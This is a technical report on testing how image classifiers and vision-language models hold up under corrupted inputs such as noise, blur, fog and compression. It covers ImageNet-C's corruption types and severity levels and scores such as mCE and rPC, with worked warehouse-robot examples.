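# Testing how AI perception withstands corrupted inputs

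## What a corruption test measures

A corruption test measures how well a machine-learning system performs on damaged input. The tester takes a fixed set of images, recordings or other sensor readings with known correct answers, damages them in ways that also happen in ordinary use (noise, blur, fog, compression, a failing sensor), and records how far performance falls. Speech engineers have run such tests since about 2000. The best-known version for images dates from 2019.

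The tester usually examines a perception component, the learned part of a system that turns raw sensor data into something the rest of the system acts on. In a warehouse robot with a front camera, for example, the perception component could be a neural network that labels each frame "person" or "clear" several times a second. A short control program stops the robot if the label is "person" and lets it drive if the label is "clear". The control program receives only the label, not the picture, so if the network outputs "clear" while somebody is standing in the aisle, the robot keeps driving, however carefully an engineer wrote the control program.

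### Error rates and distribution shift

Engineers build such a network, a classifier, by adjusting it on a training set: many frames, each with its correct label. They then run it on a test set of further frames that played no part in the training and count the mistakes. If 300 of 10,000 test frames get the wrong label, the error rate is 3% and the accuracy 97%. In symbols, accuracy is

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

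where *f* is the classifier, *x* an input, *y* its correct label, and *D* the distribution from which the frames come, which here means the usual run of pictures in this warehouse.

That 3% is a good forecast only for frames that resemble the test frames. If the robot moves into a cold store where frost forms on the lens, its frames will come from a different distribution. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers trained and tested a system and the data it meets later. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, explain that the resulting errors occur because training fits a network to the statistics of one collection of images, and the fit is poor when those statistics change. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained an image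 classifier on pictures speckled with black and white dots and tested it on pictures with evenly distributed grey noise. The classifier's accuracy was no better than guessing, although people see little difference between the two kinds of noise.

In the cold store, the lens, the lighting, the floor and the workers' clothes all differ, so nobody could tell from the robot's mistakes which difference caused them. A corruption test is a controlled distribution shift in which the tester changes one thing by a known amount and leaves the rest of the picture alone.

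### What counts as a corruption

A corruption is a function *c* that takes an input *x* and returns a damaged version *c*(*x*). The tester must choose *c* without reference to the classifier under test, and *c* must not change the correct label, so if *x* shows a person, the correct label for *c*(*x*) is still "person". *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explicitly assumes that the label stays the same, and notes that work on random corruptions commonly does so. This assumption saves a lot of work because the tester can reuse the clean test set's labels without anyone checking the damaged pictures, but it does not always hold.

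Fog is one. Thicken artificial fog over a photograph of a person and at some point nobody can name what is behind it. Whether the label has survived then depends on what the label is about. If it records a fact about the scene, it stands, since somebody is still in the aisle. If it records what a competent observer would answer from the picture alone, it has gone, and the only honest answer is "cannot tell". Corruption tests carry the clean label over and so go by the fact about the scene. The price is that in heavy fog the best possible score lies somewhere below 100%, and nobody knows how far below. A tester can still compare two classifiers on the same foggy frames, but cannot put the whole shortfall down to the classifier. (For the robot there is a further wrinkle: in fog like that it should stop, whatever the label.)

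Human performance does not set the upper limit on accuracy either. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) reduced the contrast of photographs, which hides an object much as fog does, and asked people and networks to pick one of 16 categories. At 1% contrast, people and two of the three networks did no better than chance, 6.25%, but the third network, VGG-16, still got 17.5% right. The pictures therefore still held some information about the objects that people did not pick up when they saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

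When a crop cuts the person out of the frame, whether the original label is still correct depends on the question it answers. If the question is "is there a person in this picture?", the right answer has changed to "clear", and a test that kept the old label would count correct answers as errors. The right answer stays the same if the question is "is there a person in front of the robot?", because the crop only hides the evidence, as fog does. The tester has to settle which question the labels answer before choosing the corruptions.

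Rotation counts as a corruption only if it leaves the correct label unchanged, which depends on the task and the angle. For a digit reader, a tilt of a few degrees qualifies, but a half turn does not, because it turns a handwritten 6 into a 9. An upside-down photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the 2018 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues included quarter and half turns among their image distortions. People coped with these turns better than networks did. Every other operation on a tester's list also counts as a corruption only for some tasks and up to some strength.

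### Three kinds of robustness

People use "robustness" for different quantities, which causes much confusion. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the image test mentioned at the start, distinguishes three of them.

**Corruption robustness** is average accuracy on damaged inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

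The inner part is the accuracy under one corruption, say motion blur of a given strength. The outer part averages over the set *C* of corruptions. (The 2019 paper prints one bracket in the wrong place; *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) has the formula as it stands here.)

The definition averages accuracy across corruptions, weighting each by approximately how often it occurs in the world. Suppose the robot's classifier is 95% accurate in dim light and 60% accurate in fog. Its corruption robustness is 77.5% with equal weights, but 91.5% in a building where dim light accounts for nine in ten damaged frames and fog for the rest. Testers seldom know the true frequencies, and the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built on the definition weights all its corruption types equally.

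**Perturbation robustness** concerns steadiness. The changes are slight ones, such as a shift by one pixel or a small change in brightness, and the comparison is with the classifier's own earlier output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim \mathcal{E}}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(e(x))=f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *e* is a slight change drawn from a set of such changes. The comparison no longer uses the correct label *y*, so a classifier that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. Consistency still has practical value, because a robot whose classifier switches back and forth between "person" and "clear" as someone walks towards it will stop and start, even if most of the labels are right.

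**Adversarial robustness** replaces the average with a worst case. An adversary who knows the classifier adds a change δ to the input, chosen to make this classifier fail, and a budget *b* limits the size of the change:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The subscript *p* specifies how size is measured, and one common choice is the largest change to any single pixel. Most work on the subject lets the adversary choose a new δ for each image. This is harsher than the formula read literally, which has the adversary choose one δ and add it to every image, because the minimum stands outside the probability. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses the image-by-image version, with the worst case inside the average. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* in effect does the same, because it counts an image as safe only if no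 error lies within a set distance of it. This report also uses "adversarial robustness" in the image-by-image sense.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot's frames are greyscale, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and half of them show a person. Classifier A mislabels a frame if its top left pixel is exactly 128 and labels every other frame correctly. In the clean test set, that pixel is never 128 and takes each of the other 255 values equally often, so A is 100% accurate on clean frames.

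Now add a corruption that replaces each pixel, with probability one in ten, by a random value from 0 to 255. The corner pixel lands on 128 with probability 0.1 × 1/256, or about 0.04%, so A's corruption robustness against this noise is 99.96%. For a slight perturbation, brighten every frame by one grey level. A's output changes only where the corner pixel stood at 127, which is one frame in 255, and its perturbation robustness is 99.6%. Then let an adversary alter one pixel per frame. The adversary sets the corner to 128 every time, and A is wrong on every frame. (With a single δ for all frames the adversary would get almost nowhere: adding a fixed amount to the corner pixel moves only one frame in 255 onto 128, and A would keep 99.6%.)

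Classifier B outputs "person" for every camera image, so the robot never moves. It is right half the time, and fog, noise or an attack doesn't change its accuracy.

| | Clean accuracy | Corruption robustness | Perturbation robustness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 99.96% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Classifier B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

In real networks, accuracy on corrupted images and steadiness under slight perturbations are partly separate. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. VGG networks did worse than the newer ResNets on corrupted images but were at least as steady under slight perturbations. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, made one VGG network more accurate on corrupted images but less steady on perturbed ones. Hendrycks and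 Dietterich do not consider this a fundamental trade-off, because larger networks improved on both measures.

When a picture's scale changed slightly from frame to frame, a ResNet-18's top answer changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or about once in every six or seven steps. Some of those changes would be harmless to a robot, because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and a switch from one breed to another counts as much as any other change.

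Adversarial logit pairing is a training method designed to defend networks against adversarial attacks, but other researchers soon found ways around it. Oddly, it still made a network more stable under common perturbations, which changed the network's answer 41% less often after this training. Hendrycks and Dietterich say only that the interplay between robustness to attacks and robustness to common perturbations needs to be better understood.

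### Tests before 2019

Speech researchers had developed most parts of such a test two decades earlier. The Aurora project, which set out to standardise the software that prepares speech for recognition, distributed recordings of spoken digits with background noise mixed in. ISLRN's catalogue entry, *AURORA Project Database 2.0* (2014), mentions a test set whose noises differ from those in the training set. *Adversarial Multi-Task Deep Learning for Noise-Robust Voice Activity Detection* (2022), which still uses the data, lists the training noises as a subway, a crowd, a car and an exhibition hall. The tests use those four and four new ones (restaurant, street, airport, train station), at levels from 20 decibels down to −5. At 20 decibels the speech has a hundred times the energy of the noise, at 0 the two are equal, and at −5 the noise has about three times the energy of the speech. Hirsch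 (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, applied the method to sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, with two sets of microphone recordings, each clean and with six separate noises, which made 14 versions of one test. Researchers also compared machines with people. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people even on quiet, read speech. That gap has largely closed. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* rates modern recognisers in noise as anywhere from normal to mildly impaired by human standards, and AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that some now surpass people.

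In vision, the comparison with people became prominent around 2017, once networks had matched them on clean photographs. Dodge and Karam had 15 people and three networks sort pictures of ten breeds of dog at five strengths of blur and five of noise, showing the worst version of each picture first so that nobody could answer from memory of a clearer one. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures. On damaged ones people did much better, even than networks with extra training on the same kind of damage, and the two groups made different mistakes. In 2017 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, a modest amount of pixel noise cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.91% to 44.02%, and people's only from 80.50% to 75.13%. Under heavy noise, two of the networks labelled practically every picture "bottle". A warehouse robot whose classifier settled on "clear" in the same way would keep driving.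 All these networks date from 2015 or before, and the figures describe that generation. The figures are also hard to compare, since each group chose its own categories, distortions and strengths. Partly for that reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted one fixed set of corruptions, to stop researchers from changing the test or picking the results that suited them.

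## Corruption types and severity levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a fixed set of damaged images, from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per category. They damaged every photograph in 15 ways, called corruption types, and at five strengths for each type, called severity levels and numbered from 1 (mildest) to 5. This makes 75 damaged copies of the collection, or 3.75 million images.

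| Group | Corruption types, with a typical cause |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (light arrives in discrete particles), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus blur (lens out of focus), glass blur (frosted glass), motion blur (fast camera movement), zoom blur (camera moving quickly towards the object) |
| Weather | snow, frost (ice on the lens or window), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
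| Digital | contrast (lighting and the object's colour), elastic transform (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation (enlarging a low-resolution image), JPEG compression |

The groups are loosely defined, since "noise" and "blur" describe how a picture looks, "weather" describes the source of the damage, and contrast is in the digital group although it depends on lighting. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the damage between images of the same corruption type and severity level where possible, so each foggy image has its own cloud pattern. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

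### Four corruptions step by step

A severity level is a row in the list of settings used by the program that corrupts the images. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) published such a list for a newer test with three levels instead of five. They tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They chose the strengths independently for the corruption types that also appear in ImageNet-C, so the settings below are not ImageNet-C's.

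| Corruption type | What the level sets | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation, for pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Motion blur | length of the smear in pixels | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Fog | opacity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| JPEG compression | quality setting | 80 | 50 | 20 |

To add Gaussian noise, the program first rescales the pixel values so that they run from 0 to 1. For every pixel and colour channel it draws a random number *z* from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies it by σ and adds the result to the pixel. It then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1:

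$$c(x)=\mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma z,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The severity level sets σ. At σ = 0.10, a pixel's value typically changes by about 25 grey levels on the usual 0–255 scale.

Motion blur imitates a camera that moves while the shutter is open, so that each point of the scene leaves a streak. The program chooses a direction and replaces each pixel *p* with the average of the *k* pixels on a short line through it:

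$$c(x)(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=-(k-1)/2}^{(k-1)/2} x(p+t\,d)$$

Here *d* is a step of one pixel in the chosen direction, and the severity level determines *k*. This is the simplest version; others weight the pixels on the line unequally. A 15-pixel smear can wipe out a face in a picture 200 pixels wide but is barely visible in one 3,000 pixels wide, so the same setting can damage images from one camera more than those from another.

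For fog the program first needs a cloud pattern, and Hendrycks and Dietterich generate theirs with the diamond-square algorithm, a method that graphics programmers also use for artificial landscapes. It starts with random values at the four corners of a square. The centre of the square gets the average of the corners plus a random amount, and the midpoint of each side gets the average of its nearest neighbours plus a random amount. This leaves four smaller squares, on which the program repeats both steps with smaller random amounts, and so on until every pixel has a value. The early, large amounts produce broad banks of fog and the later ones produce wisps. In its simplest form, the last step mixes the cloud pattern *m* into the picture with a weight *a*, which the level sets:

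$$c(x)=(1-a)\,x+a\,m$$

With *a* = 1, none of the picture would remain. The "opacity" of 1.0 in the table cannot mean *a* = 1, because fog at that setting is not among the five most harmful types for any of the models. This kind of artificial fog is also equally thick in front of near and distant objects, whereas real fog hides distant objects first.

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail. The program separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength *F* of each pattern to a multiple of a step size *q*:

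$$F'=q\cdot\mathrm{round}(F/q)$$

Any pattern weaker than half a step disappears. Fine patterns mostly have the largest steps, so they disappear first, and at low quality the edges of the blocks start to show. The quality setting scales all the step sizes together. In the widely used libjpeg software, the steps are 0.4 times the standard size at quality 80 and 2.5 times at quality 20. The effect of a ten-point drop depends on the starting quality. Going from 80 to 70 makes the rounding one and a half times as coarse, while going from 20 to 10 makes it twice as coarse.

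### Comparing levels across types

The same severity level may be stronger for one corruption type than for another. So if the warehouse robot's classifier is right on 85% of frames at level 3 of fog and on 70% at level 3 of Gaussian noise, it is not necessarily worse at handling noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog hides an object's category more often than a change of brightness does, and they correct for such differences in difficulty when they compute scores.

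Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes a picture. They applied 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions to photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, and compared each damaged photograph with its original. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

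$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared change in a pixel, for pixel values from 0 to 1. A lower PSNR means a bigger change. Another measure, LPIPS, feeds both pictures to a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, as an estimate of how different the pictures look to people. It is 0 for identical pictures and rises with the difference. (They also used SSIM, which compares local structure.)

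| | PSNR, level 1 | PSNR, level 3 | PSNR, level 5 | LPIPS, level 1 | LPIPS, level 3 | LPIPS, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Motion blur | 23.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

By LPIPS, Gaussian noise at level 1 changes a picture more than fog or JPEG compression does at level 3, and JPEG compression at level 5 is only about as strong as noise at level 2. The ranking also depends on the measure, since fog at level 3 changes a picture more than noise does by PSNR but less by LPIPS. Fog shifts the brightness of nearly every pixel by a lot, but the outlines of objects often survive.

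The steps between levels within a type are also uneven. Fog lowers the PSNR by 1.0 decibel between levels 1 and 2 but by only 0.1 between levels 3 and 4. Elastic transform changes the picture most at level 2 and least at level 3 by both PSNR and LPIPS. Glass blur, which smooths the picture and shuffles neighbouring pixels, is slightly milder at level 2 than at level 1 by PSNR, although its LPIPS rises at every level. All these values are for COCO photographs and could differ for ImageNet's, especially for blurs whose size is set in pixels.

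Level names from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. In Becker and colleagues' measurements, level 2 Gaussian noise in an ImageNet-C-style test has a PSNR of 19.0, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 0.11. Saxena and colleagues use 0.10 for their "high" level, so the strongest Gaussian noise in their test is a little weaker than level 2. Becker and colleagues also compared "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 in two programs, one from robustness testing and one from image-quality research, and found that the levels do not match.

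Image-quality researchers study how good a picture looks to people, for instance after compression, and they space their severity levels so that viewers can tell each level from the next. ImageNet-C, by contrast, was designed to make recognition difficult. To bring the two lines of research together, Becker and colleagues give every corruption two labels. The first is its cause, which can be the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing inside the camera or codec, or the transfer of the data. The second is its visible effect, such as noise, blur, occlusion or a colour shift. Defocus, camera movement and excessive smoothing by the camera's software all produce blur, but they leave different patterns. A robot's engineer would also fix them differently, since a shorter exposure reduces movement blur but doesn't help when the lens is out of focus.

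The scheme was tested on the object detector YOLOv10-m with 59 corruptions: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from image-quality research and 16 that imitate real camera and system failures. At the same numbered severity level, the ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally reduced the detector's performance more than those from image-quality research. The camera and system failures included abrupt breakdowns that the other two sets hardly represent. The performance drop under elastic transform should be interpreted with some care, because the warping moves the objects but the ground-truth annotations still mark their original positions.

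Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the two labels simplify damage that has several causes. They measure how much a picture has changed, which does not predict how hard recognition has become.

### What the steps could measure

A tester who wants the levels to have a definite meaning can tie them to a physical quantity. Speech researchers did this when they set the noise in their recordings at fixed numbers of decibels. For uniform fog, the share of an object's light that reaches a camera at distance *d* is

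$$e^{-\beta d}$$

where β stands for the density of the fog. At β = 0.1 per metre, 37% of the light from a person ten metres away gets through, and 14% from a person at twenty metres. An operator can measure the fog in a cold store and look up how the robot's classifier performed at that density, which the setting "opacity 0.6" does not allow. Physical units do not help in comparing fog with blur, however, and equal steps in them need not look equal or be equally harmful. The same goes for the settings of a program. The noise settings 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 are evenly spaced, but before clipping they give a PSNR of about 34, 24 and 20 decibels, so the first step is more than twice as large as the second on that scale.

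Defining severity levels by perceived quality puts all corruption types on one scale, which the tester can get from human ratings or estimate with a measure such as LPIPS. However, how bad an image looks to people often differs from how much the corruption affects a network. An image can look poor and still show every object clearly, and a network can make errors after a change that people barely notice.

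Severity levels can also be set by accuracy. The tester adjusts each corruption until a reference classifier is right on, say, 80% of the images at level 1, 60% at level 2 and 40% at level 3. Fog and noise at the same level are then equally hard for that classifier. LAION-C, a newer set of corrupted images, has calibrated levels. However, the levels will still be uneven for a classifier with different weaknesses. Testers also can't use the scale to compare how hard fog and noise are for the reference, since they have made them equal. The reference must be a different classifier from the one under test, because corruptions must not be tailored to the model being tested.

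Calibrated severity levels are probably the most useful for comparing many classifiers, and physical levels for deciding where a particular robot may drive. ImageNet-C has only five settings for each corruption type, and they are neither calibrated nor physical.

### When a higher level does less harm

One would expect a higher level of the same corruption to do more harm. Saxena and colleagues tested this on 11 openly available vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Their main results cover the nine models that answer directly. The other two, both Qwen models, write out a chain of reasoning first.

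The nine models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections: 869 from MMBench, which tests how well a model sees, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten options each. The pictures matter far more in MMBench, where removing them lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues damaged the pictures with 42 corruption types, each at low, mid and high severity, and with seven changes that have no severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down, which produced 133 damaged versions of each test.

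For every model and corruption type they computed the drop Δ, which is the accuracy on clean pictures minus the accuracy on damaged ones. They counted a monotonicity violation whenever

$$\Delta_{\text{low}}>\Delta_{\text{mid}}\quad\text{or}\quad\Delta_{\text{mid}}>\Delta_{\text{high}}$$

They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the level and the drop. It is 1 if the drops come in the same order as the levels, −1 if they come in the reverse order, and 0 on average if the order is random.

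| | Violations | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% | 0.34 |

(Their main text leaves ties out of the count, but a caption in the appendix reads as though ties were violations. With so few questions, ties between mild corruptions must be fairly common.)

Glass blur is the clearest case. At its low level it cost the nine models 8.1 points on MMBench on average, and the harm shrank as the level rose:

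| Drop on MMBench under glass blur | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL family | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 family | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

JPEG compression at the high level, by comparison, lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur is harmful because these models cut a picture into small patches, and shuffled pixels make the patches unlike those from training. This might explain why glass blur hurts, but not why it hurts most at the low level. In their list of settings for glass blur, only the amount of smoothing changes with the level. One untested explanation is that, if the shuffling stays the same, more smoothing could remove some of the jagged texture that the shuffling leaves behind and make the picture easier to read.

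Saxena and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude from results like these that visual severity is a poor guide to difficulty. For most corruptions, a higher level does more harm, though a few types are sharp exceptions. The nine models and 42 types give 378 combinations at each level. On MMBench, scores fell by more than ten points in 2 of these combinations at the low level, 9 at the mid level and 38 at the high level. Both cases at the low level were glass blur.

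Chance probably accounts for many of the violations on MMMU-Pro. Low-level damage turned an average of 2.2% of the answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right, a net drop of 0.4 points. With 532 questions, the standard error of such a drop is about 0.9 points, twice the drop. Saxena and colleagues argue that chance cannot explain the violations because they fixed all the random choices in advance and a second run would give the same numbers, but another 532 questions from the same source would give different numbers.

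The two MMMU-Pro figures are also consistent with the drops often being ordered by chance. Three drops can come in six orders, and five of the six are violations. If the levels put the drops in the right order in a third of the cases and the order were random in the rest, the violation rate would be 2/3 × 5/6, or 56%, and the mean correlation would be 0.33. The published values are 56.1% and 0.34. Other mixtures could give the same numbers, so the match doesn't prove this explanation, but it shows that such results can appear even if the levels aren't misleading. The models' MMMU-Pro scores also had little room to fall, because the models answered many of the questions almost as well without the picture.

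Saxena and colleagues also report that the models' scores fall much less with noise and compression than with changes to a picture's geometry. The largest drops, 26 to 34 points on MMBench, came from enlarging the picture by a factor of six. The settings may explain part of this contrast, because the strongest Gaussian noise in the study is mild by ImageNet-C's standards. Mirroring a picture, which lowered scores by 6.9 points, can also change the correct answer, for example if the question is what stands to the left of the car. Reasoning at length did not protect the models from corrupted pictures. Among the Qwen models, corruption lowered the MMMU-Pro score by more than ten points in 1.3% of tests with direct answers and 13.2% of tests with the two reasoning models, which also had higher clean scores and so more points to lose.

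A severity curve plots a model's accuracy against the severity level. Its shape depends on the spacing of the levels as well as on the model, so a sudden fall between levels 3 and 4 may only reflect a jump in the corruption program's settings. If accuracy rises at a higher level, the tester should first check whether the damage grew (for elastic transform, it did not) and then whether the rise is larger than chance would produce. Comparing two models on the same images is safer because the spacing is the same for both.

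A model that passes at the highest severity level may still fail at lower ones. Gemma 3 lost 5.5 points under the strongest glass blur but 10.7 under the mildest, so testing only the strongest would have missed the larger loss.

### The dispute over level 5

Some researchers leave out the most severe level of corruption. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet-C to study steering, which here means editing a vision model's internal representation of an image to remove the influence of an unwanted feature. It excludes level 5 because the damage often hides the object and, in the researchers' view, makes classification impractical. As evidence, it includes example pictures and a chart showing that the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, falls most at level 5. But accuracy would also fall sharply if the objects were still visible and CLIP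 were bad at finding them. The paper doesn't report testing whether people can still recognise the objects, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

There is still a good argument for their decision. If the object has vanished from the picture, the only way to get the label right is to guess, perhaps from the background. A classifier that labels blue images "boat" will score better on such pictures than one that doesn't, without recognising any object. Images that no classifier could get right also add the same errors to every model's total, which makes real differences between models look smaller. Zaigrajew and colleagues also wanted to know whether steering, by removing the corruption from the model's representation, restores the right answer, and steering can't restore information that the picture no longer contains.

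Dropping level 5 for every corruption type would remove the wrong images, because the levels are so uneven across types. JPEG compression at level 5 has an LPIPS of 0.42, well below the 0.51 of Gaussian noise at level 3, and few people would have trouble with it. Discarding only unrecognisable pictures would require a different cutoff for each type, and some types may not need one. Networks may also be able to use pictures that people cannot make out, since VGG-16 beat human viewers at 1% contrast. The standard ImageNet-C score adds up the errors from all five levels, so results without level 5 cannot be compared with published ones.

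The robot will sometimes get very bad frames, such as when frost completely covers the lens, and the engineer needs to know whether the classifier then outputs "clear". Level 5 can test this, but accuracy is the wrong score because the robot should stop in such conditions whatever the label. A tester can keep level 5 for this purpose and report it separately from the levels at which people still recognise the objects.

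## Turning the results into a score

A full ImageNet-C run produces one error rate for the clean photographs and 75 for the corrupted ones. Those 75 form the corruption grid, with one error rate for each pair of corruption type and severity level. Ranking twenty models by comparing their grids cell by cell is impractical, so testers condense each grid into one or two numbers. They can do this in several ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite order.

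Suppose the warehouse robot's network now has to name what is in front of it, such as a person, a forklift, a pallet or an empty aisle. An engineer tests two candidate networks, A and B, in artificial fog, along with an older network that serves as the baseline.

| Error rate in fog | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
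| Model B | 30% | 34% | 38% | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| Baseline | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

### Corruption error and mCE

For each corruption type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five levels and divide by the baseline's total. The result is the corruption error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption type *c* at level *s*. In fog, A's errors add up to 200 and the baseline's to 350, so A's corruption error is 57%. B's is 210/350, or 60%, so A does better.

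Dividing by the baseline's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty. If fog is hard for every model, the baseline also makes many errors on it, so a model's large errors are divided by a large number. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors over all 15 types. ImageNet-C uses AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the baseline, so AlexNet's mCE is 100%.

### Relative mCE

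A's error in fog climbs by 50 points between clean frames and level 5, and B's by only 20. To capture this, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative corruption error from the rise above the clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{base}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

A's errors are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points above its clean error, a total of 150. The baseline's errors rise by the same amounts above its own clean error, so A's relative corruption error is 100%. B's errors rise by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 points, a total of 60, so its relative corruption error is 60/150, or 40%, which is much better than A's. The relative mCE is the average of a model's relative corruption errors over all corruption types.

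The brackets inside the sums matter. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without them, so a reader could subtract the clean error only once, from the total of five errors. A would then score 190/310, or 61%, and B 180/310, or 58%, which are almost the same. Their published results show that the clean error should be subtracted at every level. AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise is 88.6% and its clean error is 43.5%. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has a corruption error of 80% for this noise, so its average error is about 70.9%, and its clean error is 23.9%. Subtracting the clean error at every level gives 47.0/45.1, or 104%, which matches the published value, while subtracting it once gives 83%. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) includes the brackets.

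### mPC and rPC

Some tasks have no simple error rate. An object detector has to find every object and draw a box around it, and the usual measures of how well it does so differ between datasets. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, therefore allowed any performance measure *P* and dropped the baseline. Their mean performance under corruption (mPC) is a plain average over the grid, and their relative performance under corruption (rPC) is that average as a share of clean performance:

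$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{\sum_{c,s}P_{c,s}}{N_c\,N_s}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

with $N_c$ corruption types and $N_s$ levels. If *P* is accuracy, A's mPC in fog is 60% and its clean accuracy 90%, so it keeps 67% of its performance. B has an mPC of 58% and keeps 83%.

| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 10% | 30% | A |
| Corruption error | 57% | 60% | A |
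| mPC | 60% | 58% | A |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 40% | B |
| rPC | 67% | 83% | B |

An engineer choosing a network for a foggy hall should use corruption error or mPC, because these scores depend on how many frames get the wrong label. The separate results for each of the five levels are even more useful, because network A does better at levels 1 to 3 and network B does better at levels 4 and 5.

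Relative scores help researchers see where an improvement came from. If the mCE falls after a researcher tries a new training method, the network may have become better at handling damaged inputs, or just better at recognising things in general. To separate these two effects, Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC but also report clean performance and rPC. A relative score is also useful to an operator who has set the robot's speed based on clean error, because clean error predicts A's behaviour in fog much less accurately than B's.

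A relative score is not enough on its own to choose a model. A program that answers "empty aisle" to every frame has a relative corruption error of 0% and an rPC of 100%, which both look perfect. Relative corruption error can even be negative, if a model makes fewer mistakes on damaged pictures than on clean ones. *RECAP* (2026) reports this under JPEG compression for an image classifier built on a recurrent network whose internal connections are not trained. The classifier's relative mCE was 34.1%, while ResNet-18 stayed near AlexNet's 100% despite strong clean accuracy. A value as low as 34.1% means that the error rose little, but readers also need the clean error to know where it started.

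### The 2019 comparison of architectures

The same reversal appeared in the first ImageNet-C results, which cover networks from about 2012 to 2017.

| | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
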